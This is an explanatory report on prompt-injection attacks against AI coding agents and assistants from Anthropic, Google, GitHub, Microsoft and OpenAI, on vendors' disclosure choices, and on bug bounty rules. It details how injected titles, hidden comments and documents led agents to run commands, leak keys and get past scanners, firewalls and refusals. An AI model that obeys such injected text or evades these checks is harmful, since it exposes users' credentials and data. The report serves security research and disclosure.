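By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid for a report of essentially the same attack on their coding agents, but none had published an advisory or assigned a CVE. The security researcher Aonan Guan, who found the attack, named it Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", the usual term for the server from which an attacker directs hijacked machines. The attack needed no such server because everything happened on GitHub.

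### Comment and Control

The attack uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs. An outsider can open a pull request, which contains a proposed code change and a title, or an issue, which reports a bug. Either can start a job on a temporary machine, and some projects have an AI agent do part of the work, such as checking the new code for security flaws.

That machine usually holds secret keys, because the agent needs one key to reach its model and another to post on GitHub. The agent reads strangers' text on the same machine and can publish what it writes. Opening the pull request can be enough to trigger the attack, whereas most of the attacks described so far required a user to ask for a summary or start some other task.

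Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) explains that the tool pasted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. The tool also put no limits on which tools Claude could use and gave it a copy of the job's environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and often include keys.

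Guan wrote a pull request title that told Claude to run a command and report the result as a security finding. Claude did so, and the tool posted the finding as a comment that anyone could read. The same technique exposed the project's keys, which also appeared in the job's log, where few people look. An attacker could then change the title to something innocuous, such as "fix typo", close the pull request and delete the comment, according to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

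Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test other companies' agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action reads issues and the comments under them. The researchers added a fake "trusted content section" saying that Gemini was allowed to share keys, and Gemini posted its own key as a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent took more work. A person has to assign an issue to it, so the researchers hid their instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. A maintainer would see only a harmless request for help with debugging. GitHub had also built three safeguards in ordinary software, and the attack got past each of them:

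1. Copilot removed keys from the environment of any command it ran. But the programs that had started the command kept their keys, and the command could read those programs' environments.
2. GitHub scanned the agent's work for text that looked like a key before accepting it. The agent had encoded the text, so nothing matched.
3. A firewall blocked most internet addresses. It had to allow GitHub, because the agent saves its work there.

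The agent put the encoded data in a file and opened a pull request containing it. The researchers downloaded the file and decoded four credentials.

Guan gives no success rates. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of a project, so the first attack threatened only projects that had loosened this rule. The results show that three agents with quite different defenses shared a weakness, but they give little indication of how many projects an attacker could have stolen secrets from.

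### What the three companies did

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could steal anything more sensitive than the output of a harmless command, and he showed that it could steal keys. In November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It also blocked the one command he had used to read the keys.

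Guan argues that the fix is easy to get around because an ordinary file-reading command can obtain the same data. He did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. His argument is still convincing because Claude kept far more tools than it needed to review code.

Anthropic also changed the documentation. In the setup instructions for *claude-code-security-review*, it warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that makes a maintainer approve each outside contributor's job before it runs. This advice is sound, but it makes the tool less useful, because public projects most need security checks on code from people they don't know.

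Google paid $1,337 and credited five researchers. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added "guardrail prompts" to Gemini's standing instructions but had not changed its tools. Adding instructions was a weak fix because the researchers had overcome the earlier ones by writing text that contradicted them.

GitHub initially closed the report, calling the problem "a known issue" and saying it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the part of Copilot's code that removed keys from the environment, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further.

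None of the companies answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons for not publishing are unknown.

### Who a silent fix misses

A project that uses one of these tools in GitHub Actions chooses which version to run. Anthropic's setup example follows the newest version, so a team that copied it received the block on Guan's command automatically. Other teams pin an exact version, so their jobs keep running the same code until someone changes the version number. Pinning protects them if an attacker breaks into Anthropic's repository and alters the tool, because their jobs would not download the altered code.

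A team that pins its software to a specific version usually learns from a security scanner that it should update, and scanners rely on CVEs and published advisories. Without either, teams that pinned a version as a precaution keep the old flaw. Guan told Lyons that he knew for sure that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version".

The new version blocked only one command, so it would have helped such a team only slightly. The advice in the documentation was more useful, because the approval setting keeps a stranger's pull request away from Claude until a maintainer has looked at it. But a team that had installed the tool months earlier had no particular reason to reread the setup page. An advisory could have brought the advice to its attention.

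A silent fix also doesn't protect teams whose keys have already been stolen, because those keys keep working after the vendor repairs the tool. In this case, the attacker could have deleted the visible evidence. A public notice would have given teams a reason to search their old logs and replace their keys.

Anthropic has published such a notice for a closely related product, claude-code-action, which lets people call on Claude from a GitHub issue or pull request. The flaw allowed configuration files in a malicious pull request to make the action run an attacker's commands. In the advisory, reproduced by the vulnerability database OSV, Anthropic advises users pinned to a vulnerable version to update and lists the settings under which users already have the fix. OSV (2026) dates the CVE record to July 16 and gives 1.0.74 as the fixed version.

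Tenable reported a very similar flaw in the same action on February 12 and listed 1.0.78 as the fixed version. If these are two separate flaws, a team that updated only to the fixed version in the CVE record would still have been exposed to the one Tenable reported. Teams that pin the action to a specific version therefore need a notice for each flaw that gives the correct fixed version.

### The case against a CVE

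A CVE record normally lists the versions of a product that have a flaw and the first version without it. Prompt injection does not fit this format well. The researcher Mahammadli, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, called the problem "a property of how these systems handle language" that training cannot remove. If that is right, every version of every agent is affected, and a record could not list a safe version.

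This argument is strongest for Gemini. The researchers got the model to ignore its instructions, and Google responded by improving those instructions. The exception in the CVE rules for imperfect detection techniques could cover this case, since a model's written instructions are at least as imperfect as a filter.

The usual reason for fixing cloud services without public notice is that customers cannot pin an old version. That applies to Copilot's coding agent, which runs on GitHub's infrastructure, but not to Anthropic's and Google's tools, which projects download in numbered versions.

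A company can also say that it had documented the limit. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which implies that a successful injection does not break any promise. But Anthropic revised its documentation in response to his report, so earlier users may not have seen as clear a warning. The company had also rated the flaw as critical on the standard vulnerability scale, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as an expected limit that users did not need to hear about.

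The main weakness in the case against CVEs is that ordinary code was also at fault. Mahammadli blamed a common setup in which one process has untrusted data, the ability to run commands, and access to a sensitive environment. Developers choose that setup, and Anthropic's program could have started Claude with a short list of permitted tools. Anthropic fixed the flaw by changing that same program. A CVE record could have described the flaw as excessive permissions and listed the version that reduced them, without anyone having to decide whether prompt injection itself is a bug.

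The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* attributes the companies' reluctance to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents. It also objects that a stolen GitHub token does the same damage however the attacker got it. That objection is persuasive. A company unsure whether a flaw qualifies for a CVE can still publish an advisory without one.

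### EchoLeak and Reprompt

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had already assigned a CVE to a prompt injection in a cloud product. The attack, called EchoLeak, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats. Aim Security described it in June 2025.

The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed to be written for the human reader, so it got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential data in the web address of an image.

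Two further defenses should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in one Markdown format. The browser blocked images from unknown servers, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would forward the request to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It still published CVE-2025-32711, which described the flaw as an AI command injection with a severity of 9.3. This was consistent with the policy it adopted in 2024 of issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws. EchoLeak shows that a company can assign a CVE to a prompt injection even when only the company can fix it.

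GitHub may have treated the Copilot coding agent differently because of how it rated the flaw. According to Guan, GitHub first said the issue did "not present a significant security risk". A policy that covers only critical flaws would not apply to a flaw with that rating, even though the attacker obtained working credentials.

Microsoft's repairs to one assistant did not protect another from a different attack. In January 2026 the security company Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. When a user clicked a genuine Copilot link whose address contained a prompt, Copilot ran the prompt as if the user had typed it. Copilot's protection against leaking data covered only its first attempt to fetch a web address, so the prompt included an instruction to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then send further instructions. According to The Next Web,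 this gave the attacker control of the user's entire session.

EchoLeak came in through an email and sent data out through an image. Closing those gaps in email filtering and image loading would not have stopped Reprompt, which came in through a link and sent data out through web requests. Microsoft also fixed Reprompt, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Two reports with different outcomes

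In January 2026 RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a way to steal credentials through claude-code-action. An attacker could exchange them for a token that allowed changes to the project's code. The action normally works through a GitHub app, and the company warned that the app's default permissions are powerful enough to be dangerous if a job processes untrusted text.

Anthropic's own repository for the action used the same vulnerable setup, so an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached thousands of projects that download it. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days and strengthened the action further during the spring. It rated the flaws 7.8 and paid $4,800, 48 times what it paid Guan for a flaw with a higher score. Its bounty program's rules may explain some of the difference, and the danger to Anthropic's own code may have made this report more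 urgent.

Anthropic paid nothing for Ayush Paul's report about Claude's web-fetch tool, but it fixed the flaw more thoroughly than it fixed Guan's. Willison explains that Paul's website got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for others to notice.

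Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links found on pages it had fetched. This is a rollback by the definition used here, since Claude lost a useful function. But it closed the route for any website and any wording, while the block on Guan's command left other commands available. Anthropic could also make the change for all users at once, so the lack of an advisory mattered less than it did for a tool that people pin to a specific version.

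### Three fixes and one CVE

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had tested agents running in the companies' own GitHub projects. Other organizations could have inherited the same flaws because the companies gave customers similar default settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

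Meged's dealings with Anthropic show in detail what can happen when a company closes one route at a time. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, describes three fixes to Claude Code and its GitHub action in about three months:

1. The action let Claude run a few commands for saving code without approval. Anthropic had written 23 checks to catch hidden commands, but one of the approved commands had an option that could start another program. Anthropic responded by removing most of Claude's access to the command line.
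2. Claude Code still approved more than 40 commands that only read files. A second list was supposed to keep such commands inside the project folder, but it was shorter, so some of them could read any file on the machine. Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model, and added that it would be interested in a way to leak data. Meged found one, using a feature that published the agent's results, and Anthropic closed it.
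3. Claude could still read the files, so Meged looked for another way to send out what it read. He used Claude Code's automatic approval of Hugging Face, one of about 98 websites it could fetch pages from without asking. Hugging Face displays how often people download each model. By making Claude fetch particular files, an attacker could spell out a secret in the public download counts.

Anthropic's reply in the second round was reasonable on its own, because reading a file on a temporary machine does no harm if the contents cannot leave. But it meant the next researcher to find a way to get data out would again have something to steal. Guan recommended giving an agent only the tools, secrets and network access its job requires, which would have limited all three attacks.

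The third flaw is recorded as CVE-2026-54316. The record was published on June 23, about six weeks before the talk, with a severity of 6.0. The flaw is classed there as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs, and injected text appears only as a prerequisite for the attack.

On June 5, Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub action could expose a job's secrets through another of Claude's tools when the action read untrusted content, such as a GitHub issue. Anthropic had already fixed the flaw in version 2.1.128.

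Google made a larger change by redesigning how Gemini CLI decides which projects and tools to trust. Gemini CLI had approved every tool call automatically in these jobs, and Meged found that its list of permitted commands did not control what ran. Anyone who could open an issue could have taken over a project with more than 100,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) shows that Google published an advisory on April 24 with the maximum severity score of 10. The advisory had no CVE at first, according to PolicyLayer's *Gemini CLI*. Google added a CVE two months later. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) credits Meged and Devansh Batham and classes the flaw as improper input validation.

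OpenAI's flaw was in a job that ran two agents in the same folder. The first agent read a GitHub issue written by a stranger, and the second had permission to act on GitHub. An attacker could get the first agent to write a file of instructions, which the second would then follow as if they came from OpenAI. OpenAI fixed this by giving the agents separate jobs and separate copies of the project, and by protecting the instruction file from changes.

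### Whether practice changed

The CVE for Claude Code had the effect Guan had wanted for his own findings. It appeared at 17:06 UTC, and by 18:01 the software company Red Hat had an entry for it in its bug tracker. Red Hat then checked its products. Its *CVE-2026-54316* lists one, OpenShift Dev Spaces, that included an affected version, 2.1.138. Red Hat deferred the fix, so its customers remained exposed, but they could find out that they were. In its advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, Anthropic also advised people who update Claude Code manually to do so.

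It is less clear that the April criticism led to these notices. Anthropic had published a CVE for Claude Code in August 2025, before Guan sent his report, and The Next Web mentions three CVEs for another Anthropic tool. Google's advisory came nine days after Guan's post, but the related CVE credits other researchers. Google's redesign could also stop customers' existing jobs from working, so Google would have had to tell them something anyway.

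Severity does not seem to have decided which flaws received a CVE. Anthropic's flaw with a score of 6.0 got one, while its flaw with a score of 9.4 did not. Both June records describe conventional programming mistakes, such as an allowlist that permits too much. Companies seem willing to assign a CVE when they can describe a flaw in those terms, though they could have described at least two of Guan's findings that way.

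Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority in July, and SecurityWeek lists Lindsey Cerkovnik as its new head of vulnerability disclosure. These changes should help it publish notices faster, but they also let it make the first decision on whether a flaw in its own products deserves a CVE. Earlier in July, two known weaknesses in its Chrome extension had no identifier or advisory.

Researchers kept finding the same pattern in newer products. In July, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An attacker with no account in an organization could post an issue in one of its public projects and get the agent to reveal data from the organization's private projects.

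In September, researchers disclosed eight flaws across seven coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Cursor. A project's Git settings could make the agents run an attacker's commands. Four of the flaws had no patch at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). Unlike Guan's pinned teams, users of the unpatched products knew about the flaw but had no fixed version to install.

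## What bug bounty programs pay for, 2023 to 2026

A company with a bug bounty program sets rules for which kinds of flaws it will pay for. These rules influence what outsiders look for and whether a reviewer passes a report to an engineer or closes it. In 2023, OpenAI paid for flaws in its software but excluded most reports about how its models behaved. By 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all accepted at least some reports of agent hijacking, but none had a standing public program that paid for jailbreaks.

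### The first rules

OpenAI opened its bug bounty program on April 11, 2023, on the Bugcrowd platform, with rewards of up to $20,000. Fortune (2023) reported that by the next day researchers had found 14 flaws and earned an average of $1,287.50. Most payments were between $200 and $300, and the largest was $6,500. The program excluded the content of prompts and answers unless it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope (quoted in TechTarget).

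That exception should have covered the two reports of image leaks in ChatGPT that OpenAI closed as "Not Applicable" later that year, because a private conversation arriving on an attacker's server is an easily verifiable security impact.

In October 2023, Google published more detailed criteria that sorted prompt attacks largely by whom they harm (Google, 2023). It would pay for an injection that the victim can't see and that changes the victim's account or property, but not for a jailbreak, which it described as producing forbidden or false content in one's own session. Extracting a product's hidden instructions counted only if they contained sensitive information, so a finding like Kevin Liu's about Bing Chat would probably have earned nothing. Google also excluded problems it already knew about.

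### How hijacks came into scope

In October 2025 Google launched a separate bug bounty program for AI flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all outside its scope. But Particle News gives an indirect injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home as an example of what qualifies. Google pays for what the attacker accomplishes. An injection that only makes the model produce a bad answer is a content problem, and Google doesn't reward it.

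Google's payments depend on the product and the damage. For flagship products such as Search, Gemini and the core Workspace applications, it offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive data. For standard products such as its coding agent Jules, the maximum for changing an account or data is $15,000. Phishing, theft of a model and manipulation of another user's context each earn at most $5,000. Multipliers can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

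Microsoft started an AI bounty in October 2023. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code earns $10,000 to $30,000. Microsoft classifies prompt injection as "inference manipulation", and critical flaws of that type earn $2,000 to $8,000.

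In a 2024 version of its severity scale for AI systems, Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf without a click, and as important if the victim has to click. Reprompt, the attack on consumer Copilot that began with one click on a link, would therefore count as important and earn at most $4,000 as inference manipulation. It might earn up to $6,000 as information disclosure, because Microsoft pays the highest single award a report qualifies for.

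Microsoft's bounty program excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts, and types of flaw for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". The last exclusion saves Microsoft from paying repeatedly for a problem it is already working on, but its wording could cover almost any prompt injection, and Microsoft reserves the right to decide when it applies.

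Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product affected by EchoLeak, had a dedicated bounty for only a month in early 2026, and it was limited to participants in a live hacking event. Other researchers can seek rewards under a December 2025 policy that makes every Microsoft online service eligible by default, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025).

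OpenAI made its largest change on March 25, 2026, when it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) first lists agent hijacks, in which an attacker's text must reliably take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The program also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways around account bans. The top reward is $7,500, for a report of a severe and consistently reproducible flaw that includes clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

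Anthropic's public program covers infrastructure and code. Its terms of May 7, 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and do not mention prompt injection by name. Several smaller rules affect agents. Anthropic treats products in preview or beta as less important for their first month. It also treats flaws in its GitHub actions as less important unless they affect something more central. It may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk, the same amount Guan received for Comment and Control. Microsoft's terms for the 365 Copilot event offered nothing for a flaw resolved by documentation alone. Both rules give researchers little reason to report a problem that the company is likely to answer with a disclaimer.

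### Paid contests for jailbreaks

Companies pay for some jailbreaks through private programs with narrow rules. In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. The researchers tested safeguards Anthropic had not yet released, and the questions concerned high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

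A second program, in May 2025, paid up to $25,000 and lasted about a week. When it ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program to test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, including its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter the model's inputs and outputs. The reward has since risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

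OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used a similar format. It offered $25,000 to the first person to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single jailbreak prompt. Each attempt had to start in a new chat and avoid triggering moderation. The program also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts. A later version for GPT-5.5 kept the top reward but reduced the number of questions to five. It ran for about three months and required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

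The table gives each program's most recent known terms.

| Program | Pays for | Excludes | Highest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Flaws in its software and services | Prompt and answer content without a security impact | $100,000 since March 2025, up from $20,000 |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacks and other harmful actions by agents | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology (GPT-5.5) | One prompt that clears five questions | Other models and subjects | $25,000 |
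| Google AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks and other content issues | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Anthropic public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Depends on the flaw; $100 for a documented risk |
| Anthropic safeguards | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Researchers it has not accepted | $35,000 |
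| Microsoft Copilot | Software flaws and injections that harm another user | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts | $30,000, or $8,000 for inference manipulation |

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

In 2023, OpenAI gave its main reason for excluding model safety issues from its bug bounty program. It wrote in the rules, quoted by TechTarget, that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google said in 2025 that a reward program was the wrong format for content problems. It directed people to the feedback functions in its products, where a report can include the model and the context.

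A bounty works best when a report describes one flaw that an engineer can repair. People can reword a jailbreak almost endlessly, so a company that paid for every wording would pay many times for the same weakness. If it treated them all as one weakness, it would normally pay only the first person to report it. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Jailbreaks are also rarely quick to fix, because the company has to collect examples, retrain the model or its filters, and check that the new version still answers harmless questions.

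The private contests avoid most of these problems. A fixed list of questions gives reviewers a clear test. Paying only for a universal jailbreak rules out small variations, and paying only the first winner limits duplicates. A company can also wait until the contest ends and retrain its filters on everything it received.

All of these reasons also apply to the model's part in prompt injection. Nobody knows how to stop a model from ever following injected text, attackers can reword that text as freely as a jailbreak, and OpenAI had to retrain the model behind Atlas to make it more resistant. But an attacker who hijacks a model also needs a way to cause damage, and a product has far fewer of those than there are ways to word the injected text. Anthropic closed the DNS leak in Claude Code by changing which commands ran without approval, which blocked that route whatever the attacker wrote. Reviewers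 can also use the route to recognize duplicates, since two reports of data leaking through the same command describe the same flaw.

Google's distinction between a person's own session and someone else's is a weaker reason for excluding every jailbreak. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen does it in their own session, but other people could die as a result. The biology contests suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic accept this point for the most dangerous subjects.

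### The 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a hijack to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 10% of the time does not qualify, though it could still be very useful to an attacker.

If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and each agent has a 10% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, and the 900 failures may go unnoticed. An attacker with one target can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% after seven attempts and reaches about 88% after 20 (1 − 0.9^20).

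The second calculation depends on the attempts being independent. If a filter recognizes the email, it may block all 20 copies, so repeating it wouldn't help the attacker. The estimate of 100 successes is an average and doesn't require independence, only that the chance of success averages 10% across the recipients. The actual number could still vary widely if all the agents behave alike.

One argument for a threshold is that less reliable attacks take more work to check. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once needs 5 attempts if it works half the time, but 29 if it works 10% of the time. After a fix, the reviewer needs another 29 attempts without a success to be reasonably sure that a 10% attack has stopped working, and each attempt may involve many steps by an agent. A strict threshold also discourages people from submitting a single strange result that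 neither they nor OpenAI can reproduce. OpenAI also has its own automated attacker to look for less reliable attacks.

These are good reasons to demand evidence, but they don't justify 50% as a measure of danger. The announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts to make, which matters for attacks near the 50% threshold. In ten attempts, an attack that works half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, so a researcher could fail the test with a qualifying attack.

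OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd are more flexible. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes them as accepting high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. An attack that steals mailboxes 10% of the time might qualify, but a researcher who has read only the announcement may never submit it. The same post argues for a much lower threshold, perhaps a single success, which is too low for a public program because one success could be an accident. OpenAI could instead ask for a record of 30 or more attempts and base the reward on both the success rate and the harm.

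### A report on Claude's file interface

Rehberger's October 2025 report to Anthropic shows how much can depend on the reviewer's first reading. Claude had recently become able to make network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. By default it could reach only a short list of sites, mostly sites where programmers download software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the list also included the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude.

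That API accepts file uploads, and the key sent with a file determines whose account receives it. In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarize a document from an attacker. Instructions hidden in the document made Claude find the user's last conversation, save it as a file in the sandbox, and upload it to the attacker's account using the attacker's key. Each upload could contain up to 30 megabytes.

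The attack worked the first time, but Claude then refused it repeatedly, especially when the key appeared in plain text. Rehberger got past the refusals by surrounding the harmful code with harmless code. The sandbox vulnerability was the same throughout, but the early version would probably have earned nothing under a rule like OpenAI's. A success rate therefore partly reflects how long the researcher spent on the wording.

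Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue, which its policy excluded. On October 30, after he had published, it told him that such leaks were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek gives the same order of events. Publication probably led Anthropic to reconsider the report, although the company may also have been reviewing it internally.

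Rehberger proposed that Anthropic make the sandbox reject uploads to any account except the user's own. This fix required no change to the model, and it is the kind of discrete repair that a bounty is meant to produce. In January 2026, PromptArmor used the same route to take files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, as *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes. Anthropic had corrected its decision about scope, but at least one of its products still had the vulnerability.

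### What a bounty is worth to a company

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a bug bounty as a race between ethical and malicious hackers. The company first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for a severe flaw, and the hackers then decide how hard to search. Only the first to find the flaw gains anything. An ethical hacker receives the bounty and some reputation, while a malicious one makes money by exploiting the flaw. Each additional bit of effort costs more than the last, so hackers stop when more effort would cost more than it is likely to earn.

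The model gives the most profitable bounty, p, as:

p = ½ (L + W·a/b − r) − ½ · a(m + n)(m + n − 1) / (mK)

L is the company's loss if a malicious hacker finds the flaw first, W is the malicious hacker's expected gain, and r is the value of the reputation an ethical hacker earns. There are n ethical and m malicious hackers, whose search costs are a and b respectively. K is the probability that a severe flaw remains when the product is released. Each extra $1,000 of potential loss raises the best bounty by $500, while recognition worth $1,000 to the ethical hacker lowers it by $500. The term after the minus sign lowers the bounty when K is low, since the company would then get less for its money.

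When the conditions for a bug bounty program hold, the program raises the company's expected profit by replacing part of the risk of a very large loss with a known payment for a report. Without a program, an ethical hacker may also publish the flaw before a fix exists, at a cost to the company. Gal-Or and colleagues count avoiding this cost as a second benefit, assuming that a program removes it because participants agree to coordinated disclosure.

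The paper also gives a formula for how many experts a company should invite to a private program. The best number is always smaller than the number of attackers, because each added participant lowers the others' chance of winning, so they put in less effort. With 10 attackers, the formula gives about 5 experts, and as the number of attackers grows, the result approaches half that number. This may be another reason to keep jailbreak contests small, besides the secrecy companies want around biological weapons.

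Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a company with a bounty releases its product earlier, because outsiders will find some of the flaws that further testing would have caught. They limit this result to companies that can check reports quickly and deploy safe fixes, and slow patching can reverse it.

Prompt injection often doesn't meet that condition. The model assumes that the first discovery ends the race because the company then patches the flaw. That is realistic for a flaw such as an approved command that leaks data. But if a company blocks one wording of an injection, an attacker can try another, so paying for the first report doesn't stop others from exploiting the weakness. A company that released an agent early because it had a bounty would be relying on repairs it might not be able to make.

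The assumption about disclosure is also too optimistic for flaws that a bounty excludes. When a company closes a report as out of scope, the researcher has no reward to wait for and may publish, as Rehberger did with his malicious GPT in 2023. For these flaws, a company with a bounty may therefore face nearly the same risk of publication as a company without one.

The model also counts only the company's losses. If an agent leaks a user's mailbox, the user bears much of the damage, and the company has no reason to include that damage in the bounty unless customers leave or a court makes it pay. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They derive their results from assumptions, without data from real programs, so the formula is a guide to what should raise or lower a bounty, but OpenAI can't use it to check whether $7,500 is the right amount.

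### The flood of AI-written reports

The basic model also leaves out the work of reading bad reports, which became a serious problem in 2026. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists many of the changes that followed. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports. In February the Node.js project, which makes software for running JavaScript on servers, stopped accepting reports from researchers with no record on HackerOne. In March Bugcrowd said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks and announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. In May GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of every flaw.

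Anthropic's May terms contain a similar rule. The company may close theoretical or false reports written by AI as "Not Applicable", and it requires researchers to check each flaw and provide a working proof. In October Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its bounty program for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this followed a surge of invalid submissions. Google had already warned about invented and trivial bugs in March. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the pause as temporary. The pause did not affect Google's bounty program for AI products.

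AI has also helped researchers find real flaws. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, up from $17 million the year before. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* attributes the increase partly to AI-driven reports and the bounty program's wider scope.

Stricter rules reduce the number of bad reports, but they also burden honest researchers without affecting attackers, who don't use bounty platforms. In one case, reviewers would not accept leaked private keys without proof that someone could exploit them, and getting that proof would have required an actual attack. Oyama and colleagues extended Gal-Or and colleagues' model to include this burden on researchers and the company's cost of handling reports.

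In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to handle, the stricter rules leave the company worse off, because attackers find more of the flaws first. Above a certain handling cost, the company saves more on reviews than it loses to attacks. That threshold is highest for companies with the most to lose from an attack.

Oyama and colleagues chose illustrative numbers, and their model includes no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules, which is screening those reports out. The model is still useful for thinking about OpenAI's 50% threshold. A researcher with a hijack that works 10% of the time has to do more work or give up, while a criminal can use the same hijack immediately. Oyama and colleagues favor filters that remove only bad reports, if companies can make them accurate enough.

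### Are the programs good enough?

Bug bounty programs mostly work for ordinary software flaws. All four companies accept reports of them, the fixes are usually clear, and researchers use the programs. Soon after OpenAI's safety program opened, DIGIT reported that OpenAI's older security program had rewarded 417 flaws, with an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months. That average is modest for one of the world's most valuable startups, but it includes many minor flaws. A larger risk than low payouts is that large numbers of bad reports will lead companies to shut out newcomers with good ones.

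Bug bounty programs have improved their coverage of hijacks more than their payments for them. Microsoft usually pays at most $8,000 for inference manipulation and $30,000 for code injection, even though both can expose another user's data. When *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, OpenAI had paid for only six reports in its safety program, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may be robust, but also mentions low awareness and a possible wish to limit payments. Robustness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zenity's attacks on Atlas, reported two months before the program opened, were still unpatched in August.

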